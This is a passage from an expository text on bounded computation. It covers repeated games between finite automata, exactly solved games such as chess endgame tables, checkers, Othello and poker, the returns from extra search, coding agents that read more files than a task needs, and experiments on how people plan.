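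Sunehag also counts the work that produced the system. A chess engine may use a table of solved endgames, or a neural network that was trained on the results of earlier searches and can play strongly without searching. Both save work during a game but take work to build. If building a table takes as much work as 10,000 searches, and each use saves nine-tenths of a search, it takes about 11,000 uses to recover that work, not counting maintenance. An agent with limited computation should therefore value a reusable result according to the tasks it expects to face. Sunehag uses the term "acquisition depth" for the least work needed to obtain a system with a given ability. This includes the designer's work, which bounded optimality leaves out.

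A group can outperform each of its members and still need more work than a single system with their combined resources, because the members also have to coordinate. Sunehag discusses a proof about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI obtained in September 2026. Roughly 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and producing about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In Sunehag's terms, however much computation was used, the proof improves mathematicians' grasp only if it gives them methods that reduce their work on related problems.

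### Games between players with limited machines

When several agents interact, limits on computation can change which outcomes are stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the players know they will play exactly 100 rounds, they defect in every round in equilibrium. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there. Cooperating in round 99 then brings no later reward, so both defect there too, and the same argument applies to each earlier round.

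This argument considers every possible strategy. Neyman writes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the number of strategies in the 100-round game has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. (The formula for policy trees gives about 4 × 10²⁹ digits.) Neyman instead restricts each player to a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state.

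A player that cooperates until the last round and then defects has to count the rounds, which takes at least 100 states. If both machines have at least two states but fewer than 100, neither can do this. It is then an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defects, and to defect from then on. Neyman first showed this in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). The limits can be much larger than the number of rounds. The general theorem in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* requires only that at least one machine's limit grow more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. The strategies behind such results make each player remember a series of random early moves, which uses up the states it would need for counting. Halpern and Pass object that these strategies are too complicated to explain why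 people cooperate.

Larger machines can also have an advantage in games of pure conflict. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A machine with n states that plays a fixed sequence must eventually repeat itself. Neyman's survey shows that an opponent with somewhat more than 2ⁿ states can learn to predict such a machine and win almost every round. But Ben-Porath proved that if the opponent's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially in n, the player with the smaller machine can remove almost all of this advantage by choosing a long repeating sequence at random.

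Limits on machine size support cooperation, but a preference for smaller machines can destroy it. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies a game that never ends, in which players care first about their average payoff and then about having as few states as possible. Suppose both players cooperate and each keeps a state only for punishing defection. Neither ever uses that state, so each prefers to drop it, and once one player has done so, the other can defect safely. A threat can therefore survive only if the states that carry it out are also used in normal play. This rules out full cooperation, which would give each player 2 per round. In a solution, the players either get 0 each or share a total of 2, for instance by taking turns to exploit each other.

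Halpern and Pass reach the opposite conclusion about a game of N rounds in which using memory reduces a player's payoff. They consider "tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. The only profitable departure is to defect in the last round, which gains 2δᴺ, where δ is the discount factor, but requires memory to count the rounds. If δ is above 0.5, the game has more than two rounds, and using memory reduces the payoff by at least 2δᴺ, it is an equilibrium for both players to play tit for tat. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reduction of 0.25 is enough for 20 rounds and 0.011 for 50.

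The two results differ largely because the models define memory differently. In Rubinstein's model, tit for tat needs two states, one of which goes unused when both players cooperate. Halpern and Pass give the machine the opponent's last move as an input, so tit for tat needs only one state and there is no unused state to remove. Whether penalizing computation supports cooperation thus depends on which operations the modeller penalizes. Both models also leave out the computation needed to find the best machine.

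A game can have no equilibrium if randomizing lowers a player's payoff. Rock-paper-scissors ordinarily has one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for a fixed choice and 2 for a random one. Against an opponent who randomizes evenly, every move gives an average payoff of 0 before the deduction, so a player gains 1 by always playing rock instead of randomizing. But the opponent can then win every time by playing paper, to which the best reply is scissors, and so on. No pair of strategies is stable, however small the extra deduction for randomizing.

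The problem can arise even without a direct charge. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and the players generate random choices by tossing coins. After T tosses, every probability is a whole number divided by 2ᵀ, so none is exactly one third. The players can still get close enough that neither can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. Halpern and Pass also prove that if the players choose from a finite set of deterministic machines and can randomize among them for free, an equilibrium always exists, even when running the machines lowers the players' payoffs.

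## What computers have solved exactly, and what extra computation buys

The worst-case results describe how work grows with the size of a problem. The evidence for how large a problem people can solve today comes mostly from games, whose rules define every state and action exactly. If both players play perfectly, each position has a fixed value, which a program can find by working backward, as in an MDP. At each position, the program takes the best value for the player to move, and it averages over outcomes only if the game involves chance.

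A strong solution gives the value of every position that play can reach, so it amounts to a complete policy. A weak solution gives the value of the opening position and a strategy that secures at least that value from the start.

### Chess endings

An endgame table lists the outcome of every chess position with a given set of pieces. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) describes how a program builds one, starting from the positions where the game has ended. A position is winning if some move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and losing if every move leaves the opponent in a winning position. The program applies these rules in rounds until a round solves no new positions, and every remaining position is a draw. The total work is proportional to the number of positions, because the program works backward from newly solved positions instead of scanning the whole table each round.

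A table also needs some measure of progress, or a player could shuffle between winning positions forever. Many tables store the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves without either, so a full description of the state includes a move counter. Kryukov explains in *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames* that a table storing the distance to the next capture or pawn move can respect this rule without a separate entry for every value of the counter.

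The table below uses Kryukov's counts, which treat mirror images and colour swaps as one position. The sizes are for tables in the compact Syzygy format, designed by Ronald de Man.

| Pieces, including kings | Positions | Size | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 0.98 GB | 2013 |
| 6 | 3.79 trillion | 160 GB | 2013 |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB | 2018 |
| 8 | 38,200 trillion | 1,500 to 2,000 TB (estimate) | no |

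Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly 90 to 150. The seven-piece set took five months to generate on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Compressed, the set takes up about 0.35 bits per position. In the longest ending, the losing side can delay a winning capture for 1,034 half-moves. No search could look that far ahead, but a program with the table only has to look up the result of each legal move.

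Only part of the eight-piece set exists. *Op1*, an announcement from the free chess site Lichess, describes tables by Marc Bourzutschky that cover about 5 × 10¹⁴ positions and take up 63 TiB. In these positions, a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so neither can promote without a capture. A table with pawns normally depends on the tables for every piece a pawn could become. The table for a rook and three pawns against a rook and one pawn, for example, requires 175 other eight-piece tables. The facing pawns remove most of that dependence, and they can be placed in only 120 ways, compared with 2,256 for two unrestricted pawns. The tables cover 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games.

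Storage may now be a bigger obstacle than computing to a full set of eight-piece tables. In May 2026 de Man, writing as syzygy in the forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, announced a program that can build these tables on ordinary hardware. One table, for four knights against two rooks, took 5 hours and 40 minutes on a desktop computer with 256 GB of memory. That table is 48 times smaller than it would be if all the pieces were different. From this, de Man estimated about 12.5 days for each of the largest tables without pawns and perhaps a month for the largest with one pawn. Even if all 868 tables without pawns took 12.5 days each, they would need only 30 machine-years, and separate machines could build them at the same time. But the complete set has 2,520 tables, and somebody would have to host up to two petabytes of data. De Man does not expect the complete set before the end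 of 2030.

### A large MDP with chance

The sliding puzzle 2048 is an MDP with random transitions. The player slides all the tiles in one direction. When two equal tiles meet, they merge into one tile showing their sum, and the player scores that sum. A new tile then appears in a random empty cell, a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1. In *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3*, Kaneko and Yamashita (2025) computed an optimal policy for a board of 12 cells instead of the usual 16. This smaller game has 1,152,817,492,752 states, and the best expected score from the usual starting positions is about 50,724.

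The method relies on the sum of all the tiles. A move never changes the sum, because a merged tile equals the sum of the two it replaces. Each new tile then raises the sum by 2 or 4, so no state can recur. The program computes the states' values in decreasing order of their sums, and it needs to keep in memory only the values of states with the next two higher sums. At most 298 million states share a sum. On one 16-core processor, listing the states took about 25 hours and computing their values took about 40. Storing only the best moves takes less than 300 GiB. With up to four actions in each state, the number of policies could have as many as 690 billion digits.

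The smaller board with nine cells has 48.7 million states, so adding three cells multiplied the number by about 24,000. If the number kept growing at the same rate per cell, the standard board would have about 8 × 10¹⁷ states. The same machine would need around 5,000 years, and the list of best moves would take up about 185 petabytes. This is a rough extrapolation, but it indicates that a method that takes three days on one board can be impractical on the next size up.

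### Proofs from the opening

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, a million times as many as seven-piece chess. Nobody has a complete policy for it, but Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play leads to a draw. Takizawa proved in *Othello is Solved* (2023) that perfect play in Othello also leads to a draw.

| | Checkers | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 5 × 10²⁰ | about 10²⁸ |
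| Positions searched from the opening | about 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Share searched | one in 5 million | one in 6.6 billion |
| Computing | 1989 to 2007, with about 50 computers in the last year | about 1,340 years on one core |

The Othello time is an estimate based on the number of positions and the search program's speed, both of which Takizawa gives. The speed works out to 36 million positions per second on a 3 GHz core.

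A proof can skip so much because a player needs only one good move at each turn. To prove that Black can at least draw, a program must consider every White reply but only one Black move in each position. Alpha-beta search, a standard method, exploits this. With ten moves per position and ten turns, the full tree has ten billion endpoints. If the program always tries the best move first, it examines only about 100,000 of them. Kaneko and Yamashita note that this shortcut does not work for 2048, because every possible new tile contributes to the average.

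To solve checkers, Schaeffer and colleagues first worked backward to solve all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and compressed the results into 237 GB. They then searched forward from the opening until each line of play reached one of these positions. They had to examine only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings. Storing the whole proof would have taken many tens of terabytes, so they kept only the top ten million positions. When a game goes beyond them, the program recomputes the rest in about two minutes.

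Both solutions guarantee at least a draw to a player who follows them from the start, but the player may miss a win if the opponent blunders. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) defines an intermediate standard that avoids this problem. It requires the value of every position that can arise when one side plays its designated best moves and the other plays any moves. Such a solution can leave out positions that arise only after both sides have made mistakes.

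Computers still cannot solve Go on quite small boards. One common rule, positional superko, forbids any move that repeats an earlier board position, so the legal moves depend on the game's history as well as the current position. Standard solving techniques that look only at the current board can therefore give wrong answers. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) presents a solver that corrects this problem and is often orders of magnitude faster than its predecessors, but the size of a proof still grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. At that rate, a proof for a 6 by 6 board would be between 500 and 10,000 times as large as one for a 4 by 7 board.

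Sometimes a program can compute answers so quickly that there is little reason to store them in a table. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) reports a solver for a small two-player card game that finds the best move in any position in about 0.4 milliseconds. The solver took 92 minutes on 20 cores to solve all 15,765,750 possible deals.

### Hidden cards

In poker the players cannot see each other's cards, so positions have no fixed values of their own and working backward from the end of the game fails. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a solution, first published in 2015, for a two-player version with fixed bet sizes. The game has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states, but only 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, because a player cannot tell many of the states apart. Each decision point offers at least two actions, so the number of pairs of deterministic policies,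 one for each player, has more than 96 trillion digits.

Even small versions of poker have too many strategies to enumerate. Leduc hold'em, with six cards and two betting rounds, has 288 decision points and more than 10⁸⁶ deterministic strategies. The solver that Bowling and colleagues used works on individual decision points instead of comparing whole strategies. It plays against itself over many iterations. At each decision point, it keeps a running total for each action, called its regret, of how much more that action would have earned than the strategy the solver was using. In the next iteration, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. The average of its strategies over all iterations approaches an equilibrium, and the solver's memory use grows with the number of decision points rather than the number of strategies.

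Storing the numbers would have taken 262 TB without compression, which cut this to 11 TB. The computation took 68 days on 4,800 processor cores, or about 900 core-years. A perfect opponent could still win, on average, 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand against the resulting strategy. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because luck would obscure an error below about one thousandth of a big blind per hand even over a lifetime of play, which they take as 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands.

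Opponents are much easier to plan for than teammates. Aras and colleagues reported in 2007 that solving the two-agent tiger problem at horizon 4 took 72 seconds, though the solution had just 30 decision points. In two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, so if neither player can improve alone, both strategies are optimal. Teammates can get stuck at a pair of policies that neither can improve alone, even though a joint change would help both. A solver for teams therefore has to establish that no better combination exists. The single-agent version of the tiger problem avoids this difficulty, which is partly why Kaelbling and colleagues could solve it out to 105 steps.

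### Why a record is not a limit

In the late 1990s, Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote that researchers were nowhere close to solving full-scale poker, and that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so." The largest poker game solved exactly or nearly exactly had 3.94 million decision points in 2005 and 38 billion in 2012. The game solved in 2015 had 13.8 trillion, after equivalent ones were merged. Much of this progress came from better algorithms. The memory needed by efficient linear programs for such games grows with the square of the number of decision points, while the memory needed by the regret method grows in proportion to the number.

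Faster machines also reduce the time needed to solve a game. Solving the checkers positions with up to eight pieces took from 1989 to 1996 the first time, but only one month when it was repeated in 2001.

Solving a problem shows that its size is feasible with a particular method and machine, but a problem that remains unsolved may still be solvable. The theorem that chess is EXPTIME-complete doesn't establish whether ordinary chess can feasibly be solved, because it applies to boards of every size, and the 8 by 8 board is a single finite problem. Kryukov cites an upper bound of 2¹⁵⁵ on the number of chess positions. If the true number were close to that, a table as compact as the seven-piece one would need about 2 × 10⁴⁵ bytes. That would make the table infeasible, but it wouldn't rule out a proof from the starting position that skips nearly all other positions.

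### What more search buys

The Othello project lets us compare quick estimates directly with exact answers. Takizawa ran the search program Edax for ten seconds on each of nearly three million early positions, and for longer on close ones. The ten-second searches add up to about one core-year. Takizawa then used the estimates to choose 2,587 positions whose predicted values, if correct, would prove that perfect play ends in a draw. The exact search confirmed all 2,587 predictions, but took more than a thousand times as much computation.

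For these positions, the extra computation made the results certain but didn't find better moves. Edax's perfect score doesn't mean that it is always right, because Takizawa used its predictions to choose which positions to prove. Deeper in the game, some estimates were wrong and the program had to find more positions to solve. Much of the work also went into positions where one side seemed clearly ahead, so a solver could not have saved time by assuming their results.

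Exact answers have made more of a difference in chess endings. Lichess gives the example of a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi that ended in a draw, although Lichess's endgame tables show a win for White. In an ending from the 1984 world championship match, analysts needed about thirty years to establish that Black had only one drawing move, which the tables now show at once.

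The computation needed to search a fixed number of steps ahead grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten moves per position, ten times as much computation adds one step to a full search, or two if alpha-beta pruning works perfectly. How much the extra steps help depends on the problem. The following values are for the machine that its owner can run or repair, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a new search in every period.

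| Steps ahead | Action sequences searched | Value from a good machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 15.40 |
| 2 | 4 | 32.92 |
| 3 | 8 | 33.68 |
| 4 | 16 | 32.92 |
| 5 or more | 32 or more | 33.68 |

The second step more than doubles the value, and the third adds about 2 percent. The fourth makes the policy worse again, because when exactly four periods are left, the owner of a worn machine should run it. The gains from extra steps can also arrive late. In the earlier choice between 98 now and a stream of payments worth 99, the first 458 steps gain nothing.

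Sampling has similar irregularities. Suppose Sam is healthy and plans two weekends ahead by sparse sampling, as in the earlier example. Partying is better than relaxing by 1.40, but the chance that Sam chooses to relax by mistake depends on the number of samples per action.

| Samples per action | Simulator queries | Chance of the wrong choice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 28% | 0.40 |
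| 2 | 20 | 47% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 42 | 19% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 420 | 11% | 0.15 |
| 30 | 3,660 | 0.6% | 0.01 |

Two samples are worse than one. If Sam gets sick in one of two sampled parties, which happens 42 percent of the time, partying looks slightly worse than relaxing when none of the relaxing samples include sickness. Going from 3 to 10 samples takes ten times as many queries and reduces the loss by less than half. Going from 10 to 30 removes nearly all of the remaining loss, a gain of 0.14, but takes more than 3,000 further queries.

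In poker, the bound on the solver's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many iterations. In practice, the solver converges considerably faster than the bound guarantees.

A fixed search budget wastes effort because most decisions need little search and a few need a great deal. A planner does better if it can tell them apart, as Hay and colleagues' Go program did when it saved unused simulations for later turns.

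### Language-model agents that read too much

Language-model agents that edit software face this choice at every step, when they decide whether to read another file or make the change. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) describes an agent asked to replace one icon on a web page with another the page already used. The agent spent several minutes rereading the project before making a two-line change.

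To measure such waste, Yin and Feng define the cost of a run as a weighted sum of its time, its tokens, its calls to tools and the number of files it reads in full. They compare this with the cost of the cheapest run that succeeds reliably:

$$\text{redundancy} = \frac{\text{actual cost} - \text{minimum cost}}{\text{minimum cost}}.$$

A redundancy of 4 means the agent used five times the resources it needed. The measure applies only to successful runs, so an agent can't score well by using few resources and failing.

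Their proposed agent first estimates which files and steps a task requires. It makes the smallest plausible change, checks the result, and reads more only if the check fails. This resembles a stopping rule with a quick test of whether to continue. Yin and Feng tried it on 121 simulated edits, ranging from single-file changes to changes across a whole code base. Both the agent and the strongest baseline succeeded on every edit, but the agent cost 85 percent less, used 91 percent fewer tokens and read 92 percent fewer files. Compared with an agent that already adjusted its reading to the task, the saving was 16 percent, which is a better guide to what the initial estimate adds.

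In the simulator, every policy can perform an edit equally well. Only the amount of reading varies, so its minimum can be calculated exactly, but extra reading can't improve an edit as it might in real work. Yin and Feng therefore ran a second test in which a live agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, edited a real open-source library, and the library's own test suite graded each change. The agent still read more than it needed to, but the excess was smaller than in the simulator. The proposed method was the cheapest and fastest at a comparable success rate. Its one failure occurred because it reached the model provider's request limit, not because it made a wrong edit.

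An agent can also vary how long it reasons before each step. Yin and Feng cite Ares, a 2026 system that chooses a level of reasoning effort for every step and used up to 52.7 percent fewer reasoning tokens with similar success. Such savings depend on the mix of tasks. An agent that works mostly on easy edits can save a lot of computation by stopping early, but if it underestimates the effort a hard problem needs, it makes a failed attempt and still has to run the full search.

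## Experiments on how people plan

Most of a person's planning is invisible. Experimenters see the final choice, which many different trains of thought could have produced. They therefore either make people pay for information they would normally work out in their heads, or infer the thinking from patterns in many choices.

### Paying to look ahead

In a computer task called Mouselab-MDP, a player moves a cartoon spider three steps across a web. Each of 16 locations holds −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, with equal probability. Four paths lead out from the centre, and each ends in a choice between two final locations, which makes eight routes. The player clicks on a location to reveal its points, and must wait three seconds after each click. The player can click only on locations next to the start or next to one already revealed. The clicks represent steps of thought, and the wait represents the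 time and effort they take.

Choosing where to click is an MDP of the kind Hay and colleagues described. It has more than four billion states, one for each possible pattern of revealed points. A player who stops clicking takes the route with the highest expected total, counting every hidden location as zero. The experimenters used dynamic programming to compute the best policy for any given cost per click.

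The first click is worth 3.75 points. It has a one-in-four chance of revealing a gain of 10 and the same chance of revealing a gain of 5. If it reveals a loss, the player can take another path, which is worth 0 on average. If a click costs more than 3.75 points, the player should move without clicking.

Suppose the first click reveals 10. No single further click can improve the choice, because another first step can at best tie, and a loss at the second location on the same path can at worst lower that path's expected total to 0, the value of any unexplored path. A player who looks only one click ahead would therefore stop. But two more clicks, on the second location and then on one of the two final ones, let the player choose between the final locations, which raises the expected total by 3.75 points. If each click deducts 1.5 points, the two clicks deduct 3, so the best policy is to continue.

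In the first experiment, 95 people played 25 webs each. On average they earned 0.92 points per web less than the best policy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have. Their main weakness was deciding when to stop clicking. The best policy stops mainly when one route is well ahead of the next best. People responded to this lead too, but only about a third as strongly.

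The experimenters fitted a cost per click to each person and tested the predictions on webs left out of the fitting. The optimal policy gave the best predictions for 45 people, and versions of a simpler rule, which always explores the most promising path, did so for another 41. The simpler rule is nearly optimal in this web, so the experiment provides little evidence about which of the two strategies people follow.

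Later experiments varied where the large gains and losses were. Among 298 people, those whose large amounts were only at the start of each path tended to compare first steps, while those whose large amounts were only at the end tended to follow one path all the way. In a third experiment, 291 people could click anywhere. When the largest amounts were at the ends, people usually looked there first. When all locations had the same range of amounts, people worked forward from the start in 92 percent of clicks, compared with 76 percent for the optimal policy. This habit did little harm.

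These results show people adapting to a problem's structure, but under favourable conditions. The screen continued to display everything they had found, nothing in the web moved at random, and they had practice with immediate feedback. People may plan less well when they have to do it in their heads.

### When people look only one step ahead

In *Costly Information Acquisition*, Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006) used simpler games in which each piece of information had a price in dollars. In one game, the player could take a sure $1 or pay $1 to find out whether a risky project was a winner. They could take a risky project only after finding that it had won.

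| Project | Prize | Chance of winning | Gain from investigating it alone | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $21 | 9% | $0.80 | $9.89 |
| Likely winner | $10 | 76% | $5.84 | $8.68 |

The index is the sure payment that would make a player indifferent between accepting it and paying to investigate. For a prize V with probability p and an investigation cost c, it equals V − c/p. The best policy is to investigate the project with the highest index first, which here is the long shot. If it loses, the player can still try the likely winner. A player who starts with the likely winner and finds the $10 has no reason to pay to investigate the long shot.

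The 129 students mostly chose the other order. Across five games in which the two rules disagree, 63 percent of first moves matched the one-step rule and 34 percent matched the optimal one. The price of information was explicit, so the researchers could not adjust it to fit the data.

The mistake cost people little, however. In the game above, the best policy earns $7.11 on average and the one-step rule earns $7.03. In all five games, the difference is between 2 and 10 cents. The experiment therefore shows which rule describes people better, but it gave them almost no reason to find the best policy.

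In the spider's web, the one-step rule earned much less and predicted people's clicks poorly. A single click there often can't change the choice of route until the player combines it with others, whereas a single investigation in the project task settles whether a project wins. People may look further ahead when the one-step rule would stop them too early.

### Cutting off branches

When an experiment doesn't record people's planning through clicks, researchers have to infer which possibilities they ignored. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to plan two to eight moves among six boxes. Each move had two options, so there were 4 to 256 possible sequences. Most moves gained or lost 20, one gained 140, and some caused a large loss of 70, 100 or 140, depending on the volunteer's group.

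One three-move route in this task loses 70, then loses 20, then gains 140, for a total of 50. The best alternative has only small gains and losses and totals −20. Suppose someone stops evaluating a route half the time after a large loss and a fifth of the time after anything else, and counts the rest as zero. The average estimate for the first route is then

$$-70 + 0.5 \times (-20 + 0.8 \times 140) = -24.$$

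The estimate for the alternative is higher, so this person chooses it and gives up 70.

Huys and colleagues fitted these two stopping probabilities to each volunteer. The probability for large losses was higher in 40 of the 46 volunteers. Their full model also includes an attraction to boxes that have paid well before, and it predicts 91 percent of choices, compared with 77 percent for a model that evaluates every sequence. People valued losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but this did not account for the pruning.

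In the group with losses of 140, pruning did not worsen people's best possible result, because an equally good route always avoided the large loss. In the other groups pruning led to worse results, yet the researchers found no evidence that people pruned less. They conclude that pruning is a reflex rather than a calculated way to save effort. The groups had only 15 or 16 members each, so the researchers could have missed a modest reduction in pruning. People also did better on small problems. Many accepted the loss of 70 when the whole problem was three moves long, but avoided it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence.

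### Depth and expertise

A task with six boxes leaves little room for skill, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a more complex game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. It is played on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far too many for a person to search exhaustively.

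The researchers' model of a player scores positions by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap. It searches the most promising moves first, prunes poor ones and sometimes overlooks a pattern. They define planning depth as the length of the line of best play in the resulting search tree. For 40 people who played each other, the model predicted 41 percent of moves it had not been fitted to. Its search also resembled the players' eye movements.

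Thirty people then practised for five sessions. They gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, enough to score about 63 percent against their earlier selves. In the model, deeper planning accounts for about 36 of these points and fewer oversights for about 46. Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, even though people played faster. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth also rose over their first 100 games.

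More thinking time had a different effect. Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth rose by about 0.6 moves between the shortest and longest limits, but play did not improve. According to the model, players with more time also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit of planning further ahead. This explanation comes from the same model that produced the depth estimates, so it needs a separate test.

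The estimated depths, usually four to six moves, are less certain than the increase with experience. The model's search ends at a random point, so it often continues after the choice of move has settled. When the researchers added a rule that stops the search once the choice has settled, the estimates fell, but depth still rose with experience. Deeper search also doesn't rule out better pattern recognition, the traditional explanation of chess skill. Experts were better at reconstructing the patterns that matter in this game, which may have let them evaluate more positions in the same time.

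### Problems that are hard for computers

Complexity theory classifies problems without reference to human performance, so its measures can be used as independent predictions of how hard people will find a problem. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) tested this in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* with the knapsack problem, in which the solver has to choose the items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit.

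Suppose the limit is 10 and there are four items.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 2.00 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 1.80 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 1.60 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

A greedy solver takes items in order of value per unit of weight. Here it takes A and then D, because neither B nor C fits after A, for a total value of 15. The best choice is B and C, worth 17. A solver can find it by trying each item in turn as a starting point and filling the rest greedily. The Sahni-k measure of difficulty is the smallest number of starting items this method needs to find the best choice. It is 1 here and would be 0 if the greedy method alone found the best choice.

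Twenty people tried each of eight knapsack problems twice, with 10 to 12 items per problem. They found the best set in 37 percent of attempts, but their sets were worth 97 percent of the best on average. Filling the knapsack at random would have reached 85 percent. Success fell as Sahni-k rose but was unrelated to the size of the table that dynamic programming would need, which suggests that people don't solve the problem that way. The participants' first few choices tended to be greedy.

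People also kept searching long after the average gain had dropped to zero. Murawski and Bossaerts treat this as evidence against the economic principle that people stop when more effort brings no further gain. It is evidence that people searched too much on average, but nobody told the participants when they had found the best set, and improving a good knapsack can require swapping several items at once. A long stretch without progress was therefore only weak evidence that they could not improve further. *Not so smart?*, which gave people the same eight problems, found that "smart" drugs increased effort but lowered its quality.

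Sahni-k applies only to knapsacks. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, looked for measures that work across problems. Their participants answered yes-or-no questions about knapsacks, routes through 20 cities, or 3-SAT formulas with five variables. One measure uses the gap between the target in the question and the best achievable result. For the four items above, "Can the value reach 18?" is hard because the best achievable value is 17, while "Can it reach 30?" is easy. For knapsacks, the measure divides the gap by the total value of the items, giving 0.03 for the first question and 0.41 for the second.

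Accuracy was lower when the gap was small. The gap explained 74 percent of the variation in accuracy across route problems and 47 percent across knapsacks, but only 17 percent across formulas. Every formula question with a yes answer had a gap of zero, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the gap from that of the answer. A second measure, based on how tightly the conditions constrain the solution, predicted errors in all three tasks. In the two tasks where people could set their own pace, they spent longer on problems that were harder by this measure but still made more mistakes on them.

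The results show that differences between individual small problems affect people and algorithms in similar ways, whether or not P equals NP. NP-completeness doesn't explain this, because a computer can instantly check all 32 settings of a formula with five variables, or all 64 selections from a knapsack problem with six items.

*Better together?* (2026) compares assigning six students to four rooms under two constraints with assigning eight students to six rooms under eight constraints. Without the constraints, the first problem has 4,096 possible assignments and the second has about 1.7 million. Because the larger problem also has more constraints, the comparison can't show whether size or constraints caused a difference in performance.

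Monkeys also find computationally harder knapsack problems more difficult. Hong and Stauffer (2023), in *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, trained two rhesus monkeys to associate 11 pictures with amounts of juice. The monkeys then saw five pictures at a time and had five seconds to choose a combination. They received the total if it was at most 0.8 millilitres and nothing otherwise. The monkeys beat random choice on nearly all of the 462 possible sets of five pictures.

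The monkeys' performance fell as complexity rose, though only weakly in one animal. When a solution matched an algorithm that searches for combinations, the monkey had usually waited longer before its first choice and less between later ones, as one would expect if it had worked out the combination in advance. The timing supports this interpretation because the researchers classified solutions only by which items the monkeys chose. But a study of two animals can't show how common such planning is.

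### Can a cost explain anything?

The earlier criticism of optimizing theories, that some cost can justify almost any behaviour, also applies to these experiments. If someone never clicks in the spider's web, the researcher infers that clicking costs them more than the 3.75 points it is worth, and if someone reveals everything, that it costs them almost nothing. If the amount of clicking is the only evidence, no behaviour could count against the theory.

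The web experiments answer part of this criticism because a single fitted cost also has to predict where a person clicks, when the person stops and what happens on new webs. But each participant saw only one arrangement of rewards, so the experiments did not test whether a cost fitted to one arrangement predicts the same person's behaviour in another. The researchers also improved their predictions by adding a preference for working forward, and suggested that thinking backward may take more effort. That is plausible, but until someone measures the effort separately, it too is inferred from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

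No fixed cost of attention can explain some patterns of choice. Suppose a person answers 90 percent of questions correctly when a correct answer pays $1, but only 70 percent when it pays $2. The extra attention raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, so it is worth 20 cents per question at $1 and 40 cents at $2. Someone who gives this extra attention at $1 but not at $2 is acting as if it costs at most 20 cents and also at least 40 cents. Caplin and Dean developed a general test for such contradictions in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*. In simple experiments, their subjects passed it, adjusting their attention as the rewards changed in the way the theory predicts.

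Such a test detects changes in the wrong direction, but not a failure to change. If accuracy stays at 90 percent for both payments, a large enough increase in the effort needed to do better would explain it. The same explanation could apply to people who prune just as much when pruning becomes expensive, so researchers have to measure the effort in some other way to settle the matter.

Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, measured people's aversion to complex rules by paying them to carry out rules and then asking how much they would pay to avoid doing so again. The rules correspond to the finite automata that Neyman and Rubinstein used to model players. Under one two-state rule in the online appendix, people choose x until they see a, and then y for the rest of the round. Under a three-state version, they choose x once more before switching. People were willing to pay substantial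 amounts to avoid complex rules. The amounts also depended on experience, on how the experimenter presented the rule and on whether people had to carry it out mentally, so amounts measured in one setting may not apply in another.

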